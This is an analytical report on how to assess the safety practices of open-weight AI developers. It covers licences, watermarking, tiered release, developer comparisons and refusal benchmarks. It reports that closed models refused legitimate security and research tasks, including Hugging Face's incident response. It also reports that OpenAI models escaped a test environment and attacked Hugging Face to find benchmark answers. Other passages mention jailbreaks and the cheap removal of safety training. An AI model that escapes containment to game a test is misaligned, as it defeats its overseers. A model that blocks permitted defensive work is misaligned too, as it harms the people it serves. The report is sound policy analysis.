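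Licence terms are hard to enforce once weights are released, as the reported military use of Llama shows. In November 2024, journalists reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised. But the researchers were running their own copy, so Meta had no account to close. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the case that whether people can get the weights matters more for governance than what the licence forbids. The case came to light because the researchers had described their work in a published paper, and a secret project would have been harder to find. The case does not show that Llama gave China's military a significant new capability.

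Licences have more influence over companies that host models for others. News.at reports that Mistral Large 4's licence allows further training and commercial use but requires a separate commercial licence to offer the model as a service. Mistral could make classifiers and identity checks a condition of that separate licence, which would extend some server-side safeguards to other hosting companies, though not to private copies. An assessor should ask whether the contracts contain such conditions, since the requirement for a separate licence may exist only to protect revenue.

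The clause requires a commercial licence for hosting, which would probably also disqualify the model from the EU's open-source exemption. That matters only if the model does not present systemic risk, and News.at found nothing in the company's documents to show how Mistral Large 4 is classified.

### Removing modified copies from hosting sites

Hosting sites can delete models, restrict downloads and ban uploaders. These controls partly replace a closed developer's account bans, because most people look for models on a few well-known sites.

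One difficulty is the number of models. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. A site can automatically block exact copies of a banned file by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight produces a new fingerprint. Uploaders can also move to another site. In 2025, when the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face.

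Even strong prohibitions have had limited success. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is illegal in many countries, yet Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Refusal-free language models face much weaker rules, and the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face suggest that the site does not remove models just for lacking refusals.

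There is a reasonable case for leaving many models without refusals online, because researchers use them to study how safeguards fail and security teams use them for work that other models decline. A narrower policy would remove only copies trained specifically to help with weapons or attacks. An assessor can give an open-weight developer some credit for searching for such copies and reporting them, as long as this is not counted as a recall.

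### Watermarks and lineage tracing

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common method for text, the software uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key counts the green words and calculates

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

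where *T* is the number of words, *G* the number of green ones and *γ* the share expected by chance. In a text of 200 words with *γ* at one half, chance would give about 100 green words. If there are 140, *z* is about 5.7, which unwatermarked text would reach less than once in ten million tries.

The developer of a closed model runs the software that watermarks its output, but someone who downloads a model's weights can use software that leaves the watermark out. Developers can train a model to produce the watermark without separate software, but further training can weaken or erase it, and paraphrasing the text can remove it too. For catastrophic misuse, the bigger problem is that the dangerous output may never become public, because a person who follows a model's laboratory instructions has no reason to post them.

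Lineage tracing identifies which original model a modified copy came from. The simplest form relies on uploaders to name the parent model. Investigators can also compare the weights, because light fine-tuning barely changes most of them, or test for a secret response that the developer planted before release. These methods only work if the investigator has the copy or can query it, so they are of little use against a model that someone runs in private.

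Tracing is more useful for accountability than for prevention. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified many times in different countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for harm. If a hosting site knows that 500 copies descend from one faulty model, it can warn the people who uploaded them. But neither watermarks nor tracing can stop misuse while it is happening, as a closed developer's monitoring can.

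### Split, locked and encrypted models

Some proposals would let people run a model on their own machines without giving them full control of the weights.

- **Split deployment.** The developer distributes most of the network and keeps a few layers on its own server. The user's machine has to contact the server for every word the model produces, so the developer can monitor use and cut people off.
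- **Hardware locking.** The developer distributes encrypted weights, which a secure area of an approved chip decrypts only after checking that the right software is running. That software could include a classifier.
- **Encrypted computation.** The machine does its calculations on weights that stay encrypted throughout, so the user never sees them.

None of these is open release in the usual sense, because users cannot freely inspect or modify the weights, pass on a working copy, or keep using the model if the developer withdraws permission. Assessors should compare such models with closed ones and expect similar safeguards, because the developer can still enforce them.

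Hardware locking is the closest to practical use. Cloud companies already rent out processors with secure areas, mainly to protect customers' data. Locking a model against the machine's owner is harder, because the owner can tamper with the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from leading secure processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Split deployment is technically possible, but it slows the model down, and a determined user might train replacements for the missing layers. Fully encrypted computation is still thousands of times too slow for the largest models.

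### Tiered release and the objections to gating

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a general way to choose among these controls. It would replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with tiers of access. A developer would open a model further only with credible evidence that the risks were under control, and would restrict access if there was a credible threat of misuse. Evaluators and standard-setters would define the thresholds, and governments would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse. Özcan and colleagues argue that one rule for all open-weight models makes little sense when some of the ten most downloaded are about 400 times larger than others.

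The proposal suits how an assessor has to work because it ties the control to the danger of the particular model, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because capabilities are advancing quickly and society might discover a dangerous threshold only after someone has published a model beyond it. In practice, it is hard to agree on the thresholds and on who applies them. If each developer chooses its own tier, the system would differ little from the present one.

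Supporters of open release object that access controls keep out people who need the model. Mistral argues that refusals by closed models obstruct legitimate security work. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws because they refused the task. Vetting solves this only for organisations approved in advance, which may leave out a small hospital's IT department. Mistral benefits from this argument because it sells an alternative to these models, but closed models' refusals also obstructed Hugging Face's security work in July.

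They also object to depending on whoever controls access. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, which increased European demand for models that export controls could not cut off. A tier that works only through an API leaves users exposed to the same risk. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has called American executives' warnings about AI self-serving, according to CNA. They may be, but that doesn't determine whether they are true.

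A third objection is that gates fail unless everyone uses them. 褚 reports that Chinese models accounted for about 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Users who have to wait for one company's model can therefore easily choose another. Like other arguments from marginal risk, this one is much weaker for a model that would be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability.

The objections are weakest against a short preview. Waiting 23 days for the weights of Mistral Large 4 inconvenienced most users little, since they could use the API while they waited and Mistral was already offering them GLM-5.3. A developer that refuses even a few weeks of outside testing before publishing a highly capable model would struggle to show that the delay was a grossly disproportionate burden. Months of delay, or permanent restrictions, require stronger evidence of danger.

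## How named developers compare

Assessors depend heavily on what a developer publishes. Anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it, but only the developer knows what it removed from the training data, whether it tried tampering with the model before release, and which findings would have stopped the release. Developers vary widely in how much of this they report.

### What ten developers reported in 2025

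In October 2025, Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a general-purpose text model that year. For each organisation's most downloaded model family, they read the technical report or model card to see how much the developer had written about five safeguards particularly relevant to open release.

| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
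|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Six: IBM's Granite 3.3 (a dedicated section); OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 (a paragraph each); Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 (one to three sentences each) |
| Tampering tests | One: gpt-oss (a separate paper) |
| Tamper-resistant training | None |
| Staged deployment | None |
| Tracing models and their modified copies | None |

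The documents for the other four families, DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and the academic model LLaDA-8B, mention none of the five.

OpenAI covered two safeguards, five developers covered one, and four covered none. Nine of the ten fall short if the benchmark is the most thorough developer, but only four do if it is the median developer, which covered one safeguard. A single sentence about data curation is enough to meet the median benchmark.

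Casper and colleagues' table records whether a developer wrote about a safeguard, not whether the safeguard worked, so they say it is not a scorecard. "No mention" does not mean the developer didn't use the safeguard. Some of the longer passages on data curation describe later safety training rather than filtering hazardous text out before training, and such filtering is more likely to survive tampering. OpenAI's paragraph counts as coverage even though the filtering it describes had little measurable effect.

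The gaps could mean that developers rarely use these safeguards, that they use them without reporting it, or that nobody has yet made them work well. An assessor can narrow this down by asking developers directly. A developer that has run tampering tests can share the results, and one that won't answer deserves less benefit of the doubt.

The survey also leaves out most of what closed developers do. It excludes ordinary refusal training, standard capability tests, content filters, identity checks and incident reporting, because these are not specific to open weights or because users can easily disable them. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA each published a separate classifier that hosting companies can run alongside a model, but the table doesn't count these. A closed developer would probably have blanks in several of the five rows too, since it has little reason to make its weights resistant to tampering.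 The survey is useful for comparing open-weight developers with one another, but it can't show whether any of them matches a closed developer.

An assessor should also consider how a developer treats outsiders who test its models. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to good-faith researchers, and even obstruct them legally or technically. Outside scrutiny is one of the main safety benefits of open release, so a developer that discourages it should not get full credit for that benefit.

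### Who has a safety framework

An open-weight developer can match a closed one completely on written safety frameworks. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments, under which a company must apply certain safeguards or restrict access if a model's capabilities cross a threshold. Nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The frameworks became common after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one. The 16 included Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

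The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. Its 2025 edition compared eight companies' frameworks with the governance duties in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each had a framework, but the Institute found no public one from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. All three publish model weights, as Meta did, so the form of release does not explain the gap.

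A company without a published framework may still have useful safeguards. The Institute recorded that Z.ai has a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. The Institute found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify any outside body in that situation. But Z.ai has not published a framework, so outsiders can't see where it sets the threshold or what else happens when a model crosses it.

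A published framework is also weak evidence that a company will restrain itself. Zhang notes that the frameworks are largely untested in practice, and that it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure. The assessor should start with the framework, then look for evidence that the developer applied it to the model in question.

### Profiles of the main open-weight developers

The next table combines the Institute's findings on frameworks with Casper and colleagues' survey. Both date from late 2025, and most of the developers listed have released newer models since.

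| Developer and model family | Public framework | Data curation reported | Tampering tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None found | No mention | No mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | None found | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | None found | No mention | No mention |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |
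| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Preparedness Framework 2 | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-Nano | Not in the index | A paragraph | No mention |

#### Meta

Meta's 2025 framework covers catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta will not release a model that gives significant help towards such an attack unless it can first reduce the risk. In principle, this rule could prevent an open release.

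The governance around the rule is less convincing. A leadership team decides whether to approve a release, order more tests or halt it, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell from the framework who belongs to that team. It also found no mention of audits or of a way for employees to report concerns. Özcan and colleagues add that the framework does not commit Meta to publishing its assessments. Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment, so outsiders could not check whether it had followed its own rule.

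Meta has since become more selective about what it publishes. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would be careful about what it chose to open source. In 2026 Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed but published Muse Glimmer's weights. An assessor should ask Meta why it treated the two models differently. If Muse Spark crossed a danger threshold and Muse Glimmer stayed below it even after fine-tuning, Meta applied the same standard to both. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed for commercial reasons, an assessor can infer little about safety from the decision.

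Zhang cites a 2026 Meta policy document among those that set capability thresholds for extra scrutiny and safeguards, so an assessment of Muse Glimmer should start from that document rather than Meta's 2025 framework.

#### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek and Z.ai have the sparsest records in the table. But DeepSeek's researchers did include a safety assessment in their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rated it higher when the model ran with DeepSeek's risk-control system. Only the lower rating applies to a downloaded copy.

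Alibaba reports slightly more, but one to three sentences about data curation don't give an assessor enough information to judge a filter. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's companion classifier, is a more substantial contribution, though it protects users only if their host chooses to run it.

Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, on its own servers, so an assessor can hold it to the same standard as Claude or GPT-5, with no allowance for open weights. Alibaba's lack of a framework is therefore a shortcoming in its closed releases as well as its open ones.

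#### Mistral

Mistral had published little about safety by July 2025, but Özcan and colleagues cite reports that it had committed to the EU's Code of Practice. If Mistral Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, an assessor can therefore ask Mistral for its safety framework and for an assessment of the model without its safeguards.

Mistral's more recent practice looks better than its 2025 record. It gave vetted partners access to Mistral Large 4 before publishing the weights. It has also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral claims that Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. A hosting company could use it to protect a service running any model, including one whose developer published no classifier.

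#### Z.ai and Reflection

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer journalists' questions about it, The Next Web reports. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that two months later, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

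A Concordia AI researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia had worked with Z.ai on a risk framework, so its praise is not fully independent. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), which reported the remark, also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights after release, and Fasano and colleagues soon showed that someone could cheaply undo most of it.

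Reflection, the American start-up behind Beam, reports much more than most open-weight developers did in 2025. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a long safety chapter covering biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Two outside companies tested Beam before release, Gray Swan for resistance to hostile prompts and Irregular for cyber abilities.

Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model. If a start-up can afford outside testing for its first release, Meta or Alibaba would struggle to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. In Reflection's headline figures, Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time, but that rate applies to the published model, not to a copy whose refusals someone has removed.

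#### The comparators

OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA are well-resourced companies that publish weights. Google tested Gemma 3 for dangerous capabilities with multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and reported that the models showed little knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that Google reported only briefly on data curation for Gemma 3 and not at all on tampering tests. NVIDIA wrote more about curation and also publishes NemoGuard, a companion set of safety tools.

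OpenAI was the only one of the three to report fine-tuning its model to make it more dangerous before release. Google and NVIDIA could easily have paid for such a test, but Gemma 3 and Nemotron-Nano are fairly small models, which may explain the difference better than money does. A developer can reasonably spend less on testing a model that is far below the danger level, but a company that publishes a model close to the frontier would not have that excuse.

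### Comparing hosted services directly

An assessor can send the same requests to an open-weight developer's hosted service and to a closed developer's, and compare the results.

The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's 2026 study, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

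How much the result counts against Z.ai's service depends on how SaferAI accessed the model. If it used Z.ai's API, Z.ai could have screened the requests and either chose not to or failed to catch them. If it used a downloaded copy, the result shows only how little the model refuses by itself. In CAISI's tests, a downloaded copy refused some biology requests, but those tests used different tasks, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

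*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gives models biology tasks and records whether the provider's filter blocked each request or the model itself declined it. In most set-ups tested, filters accounted for most refusals. On routine biology tasks, the provider's filter blocked 40% of requests to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined 4%.

If OpenAI published GPT-5.5's weights, the filter behind the 40% would no longer apply to downloaded copies. The model might then refuse more than 4% of the tasks, because the filter stopped some requests before they reached the model. An assessor can measure how much of an open-weight model's protection comes from server-side safeguards by sending the same requests to the developer's hosted service and to a downloaded copy. If the service refuses 60% of dangerous requests and the copy refuses 10%, those safeguards account for most of the protection.

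The 40% figure also shows a drawback, since these were ordinary research tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026) found the same problem in security work. The study gave ten models cyber tasks, some of which involved writing a proof of concept (code showing that a flaw is real) or a working exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every task of these two types, including 157 lower-risk requests for a proof of concept. Among the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ten times and GLM-5.3 never.

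The researchers used the open-weight models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to various hosts, so the results may differ from those on the developers' own services. The models also ran with different supporting software. These differences could explain some of the gap, but probably not a contrast between refusing everything and refusing almost nothing.

Neither extreme is a good benchmark. A service that refuses every exploit task blocks criminals but also obstructs people trying to repair their own systems, and one that refuses nothing protects nobody. A simple measure that takes account of both is

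*D* = *H* − *L*,

where *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *L* is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. Beam declined 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If the remaining 18.5% all count as refusals, its score is about 70 percentage points.

Claude Opus 4.8 did unexpectedly badly by this standard in *CyberDualEval*, refusing 93.0% of the lower-risk proof-of-concept requests but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, a difference of about −17 points. An assessor who counted only refusals would rate Opus 4.8 far above the open-weight models, even though it refused lower-risk requests more often. Lower-risk requests are not necessarily harmless. The scores for Beam and Opus 4.8 are also not directly comparable, because the two studies used different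 tasks.

A refusal count also doesn't measure how easily an attacker can get around the refusals. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison of hosted services should therefore include attempts to break the safeguards, with the same budget for each service.

### How the peer group decides the verdict

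A developer can pass or fail on the same evidence depending on whom the assessor compares it with. Scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected for its index illustrate this. They come from HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark that averages five tests. One of these, HarmBench, measures how well a model resists harmful requests. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Weights | Average of five tests | HarmBench |
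|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66 on HarmBench. It just passes if the threshold is the median for all six models (0.655), but fails if the threshold is the median for the four closed models (0.785). It passes easily when compared only with DeepSeek R1, the other open-weight model, and fails by a wide margin when compared with GPT-5, the best model.

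The overall averages hide most of these differences. DeepSeek R1's average is only 0.11 below GPT-5's, but its HarmBench score is less than half GPT-5's. The other tests cover subjects such as social bias and unnecessary refusals, and most of the models score close to 1 on them. An assessor concerned with catastrophic misuse should therefore look at the individual test scores.

The scores are also for unmodified models, so the almost identical results for Meta's open-weight model and Google's closed one do not mean the two protect the public equally well. The index has no scores for GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max because HELM had not tested them.

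#### All developers at the same level of capability

Comparing a developer with every other developer of equally capable models best shows how much protection the public needs, because attackers don't care what kind of company made a model. The assessor has to establish which models are equally capable, and developers' own claims can mislead. CAISI quotes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. But on a software-engineering test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

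SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, a somewhat stronger model that might need stronger safeguards. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, and on cyber both CAISI and AISI matched it with Claude models older than Opus 4.7. This mismatch weakens SaferAI's comparison a little, but GLM-5.2 still falls short, because a model that refuses nothing would compare badly with any closed model whose developer had working safeguards.

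Some differences within this group are outside the developers' control. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not yet cover open ones. An assessor should not mark down an open-weight developer for lacking a review it could not get, but can ask whether the developer arranged another outside test.

#### Open-weight developers only

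Comparing open-weight developers with each other shows which measures are practical for a company that publishes its weights. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model to look for the worst case, IBM wrote a full section on data curation, and Reflection brought in outside testers before release. Another open-weight developer would need a good reason to do none of these.

Comparing open-weight developers only with each other is a poor way to judge whether the risk is acceptable, because if they all have weak safeguards, a developer can match its peers and still leave the public badly protected. In *CyberDualEval*, the three open-weight models refused so few requests that GLM-5.3, which refused none, looks almost normal.

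#### One company's open and closed models

Comparing a company's open and closed models shows whether it applies a lower standard when it publishes weights, and OpenAI is the clearest case. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that GPT-5's reasoning version had reached the company's High threshold, so OpenAI had to show before release that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same week without enforceable server-side safeguards, but only after the model had stayed below the High threshold in the company's tampering tests.

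OpenAI therefore used the same threshold for both models, and the safeguards differed because the measured danger differed. That conclusion depends on how good the tampering tests were. It also does not show that the threshold is in the right place, since a company can apply low standards consistently.

Google could make the same case for Gemini and Gemma, Alibaba for Qwen3-Max and its open Qwen models, and Meta for Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer. Each would need to publish results for both models on the same dangerous-capability tests, with the open-weight model tested after tampering. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its leading models, so an assessor has no closed DeepSeek model of similar capability and has to compare them with other companies' models.

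## When publishing the weights itself falls below the benchmark

An assessor can treat the publication of weights as a fixed fact about a developer, like the country it works in, and ask only how well the developer makes up for the safeguards it loses. If the assessor instead treats publication as a choice, publishing a sufficiently dangerous model counts as omitting a precaution, and the developer has to justify it as it would have to justify running a hosted service without a classifier.

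### The case that publishing is a shortfall

Leading developers keep the weights of their most capable models private, so this precaution is clearly practicable. Their classifiers, monitoring, account bans and patches all depend on it. A developer that publishes its weights gives up all of these safeguards for downloaded copies, and it can't recall those copies later. Under HSE's approach, a duty-holder may leave out a recognised precaution only if something else works at least as well or the cost of the precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If keeping the weights private counts as good practice for dangerous models, a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has to meet the same condition.

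Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, but that some later ones would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". They allowed that such models might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved.

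They also expected highly capable open models to help attackers more than defenders, partly because safeguards are easy to remove and it is difficult to get users to adopt fixes. They added that attackers with access to a model can find weaknesses they could not easily have found otherwise. Researching a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and fixing them is often not straightforward.

Supporters of open release often compare it with open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open weights, opens with this comparison. On its first day, 24 July, 25 companies signed the letter (Lichtenberg, 2026), and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and argue that openness can make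 AI more secure in the same way.

The comparison with open-source software is weakest on repairs. A volunteer who finds a bug in open-source software can often fix it, which protects everyone who installs the update. A flaw in a model's behaviour is seldom as easy to locate or fix. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is about right for refusals but too strong for filtering of training data, which at least makes an attacker find the missing material.

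Anthropic did not sign the letter and competes with developers that publish their weights, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that ["Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models"](S8). In the same post, Anthropic describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei thinks dangerous ones could carry more risk than closed models because they are hard to guard and monitor and cannot be withdrawn. He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wants the tests to settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

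Amodei's position is the most defensible version of the argument for an assessor to use. Publishing the weights falls below the benchmark when tests show that a particular model is dangerous without server-side safeguards, and a developer can't fail merely because its model is open-weight.

### Models with nothing dangerous to withhold

The argument doesn't apply to a model that would be harmless even after tampering. A closed developer would need no special safeguards for such a model, so an open-weight developer gives up no important safeguard by publishing it. Such models probably make up the great majority of the text models on Hugging Face.

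Each year, fewer of the leading open-weight models are below the danger level. In August 2026, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that is neutral on open weights, reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 the following month suggest that this had already happened. An assessor can therefore no longer presume that the best open-weight models are below the danger level for cyber. There is less public evidence for biology, partly because CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive questions were correct.

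### When a company keeps its weights for profit

Closed developers also keep their weights private so that people will pay for access. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies restricted access out of competitive concerns as well as worries about misuse. A supporter of open release can reply that a safety benchmark should not include a commercial practice.

A company's motive doesn't change how much protection a measure gives. A pharmacy might lock up its opioids mainly because they are expensive, but the lock would still keep the drugs from people who would misuse them. The motive limits what an assessor can learn from the practice, however. A company that keeps every model closed, including harmless ones, provides no evidence about how capable a model must be before withholding its weights becomes necessary.

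Decisions in which a company gave something up, or which depended on how dangerous the model was, are better evidence. Anthropic turned away paying customers by limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders, OpenAI published gpt-oss only after its tampering tests, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Both open-weight and closed developers therefore seem to treat control of the weights as a safety measure once a model is dangerous enough. An assessor should present this as emerging practice, since three decisions don't amount to a settled standard.

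OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the July letter, and each keeps some of its most capable models closed. These positions are consistent because the signatories oppose a prohibition and what they call premature restrictions, but do not promise to publish their own best models. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they regard publishing a dangerous model as good practice.

### What defenders lose

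The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified copies are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so ["defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities"](S9).

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best evidence for this. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software product Artifactory. The models attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, apparently looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking benchmark.

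Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attackers' commands to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs within the company.

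The incident shows that capable open-weight models can be valuable in an emergency, but Hugging Face draws a fairly narrow lesson. It advises defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before an attack, and adds that ["This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models"](S10). An exemption arranged in advance could have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company.

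GLM-5.2 was already public and some months behind the leading closed models. The incident is therefore a strong argument against withholding every capable model, but a much weaker argument for publishing each more capable successor immediately. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 for six months, a company under attack could still have used GLM-5.2.

The attack came from closed models. The programmer who blogs as antirez cites it to argue that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He thinks the first serious AI incident will very likely happen inside a leading laboratory, perhaps while its staff are testing a new model. He may be right, and an assessor should count such incidents against the closed developer responsible. They show that keeping the weights private doesn't make a developer safe. But they don't reduce the separate danger of a criminal using a downloaded model.

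Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed COVID-19 vaccines. Software is different because a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw, sometimes within days. An assessor should therefore give the defenders' argument considerable weight for cyber and little for biology.

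### What researchers and businesses lose

How much researchers lose depends on what they are studying. Seger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of work:

- People who evaluate a model's behaviour can often do so through an API.
- People who study how to make models follow human preferences usually need to fine-tune them. An API can allow this, but some experts complain that the APIs of the time revealed too little about the underlying models.
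- People who study a model's internal workings need full or nearly full access. In 2023, however, their methods were not yet practical for the largest models.

Outside researchers also sometimes lacked the computing power to run the most capable models. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers offer special research APIs or let vetted groups download the weights. They also propose that an independent body decide who gets access, because a company might favour researchers who support its interests. They concede that these alternatives may not replace everything open release provides. An assessor can ask whether a closed developer offers any of these alternatives, because keeping the weights closed hinders research more if the developer offers none.

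Businesses lose some control over their costs and data. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations adapt a model to their needs, run it wherever they like and avoid depending on one supplier. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control. Seger and colleagues think open release helps most with progress that comes from finding new uses for existing models.

Many of these uses don't need the most dangerous models. The signatories themselves recommend reserving the most advanced capability for problems that require it and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. Businesses that follow that advice would lose far less if a developer withheld only its most capable model than they would from a rule that covered every open-weight model.

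### Concentration of power

Some supporters of open weights care less about the immediate uses than about who will control AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, and that they could decide whether people become "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". The July letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers.

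Seger and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think open release spreads control over how people apply AI, but does less to spread control over the most advanced capabilities, because a few companies hold most of the computing power, data and talent. A university that downloads a leading model can adapt it but probably can't afford to train the next one. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army.

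The harm from concentrated power is hard to express in dollars, but an assessor who leaves it out is in effect valuing it at zero. The longer a developer withholds a model, the more weight this harm should get. Publishing a few months late hardly changes who controls AI, but if every leading developer kept its models closed permanently, the effect could be large and hard to reverse.

### When others will publish anyway

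A developer can also say that withholding its model is pointless because a competitor will publish a similar one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered a version of this argument in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It noted that the risks from such models would persist regardless of American policy if other countries able to develop them did not restrict them too. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later.

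Like other arguments from marginal risk, this one is weak for the developer that publishes first, and NTIA's own analysis explains why. Once an open-weight model has a capability, that capability may be impossible to remove from circulation, so restrictions work best beforehand. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

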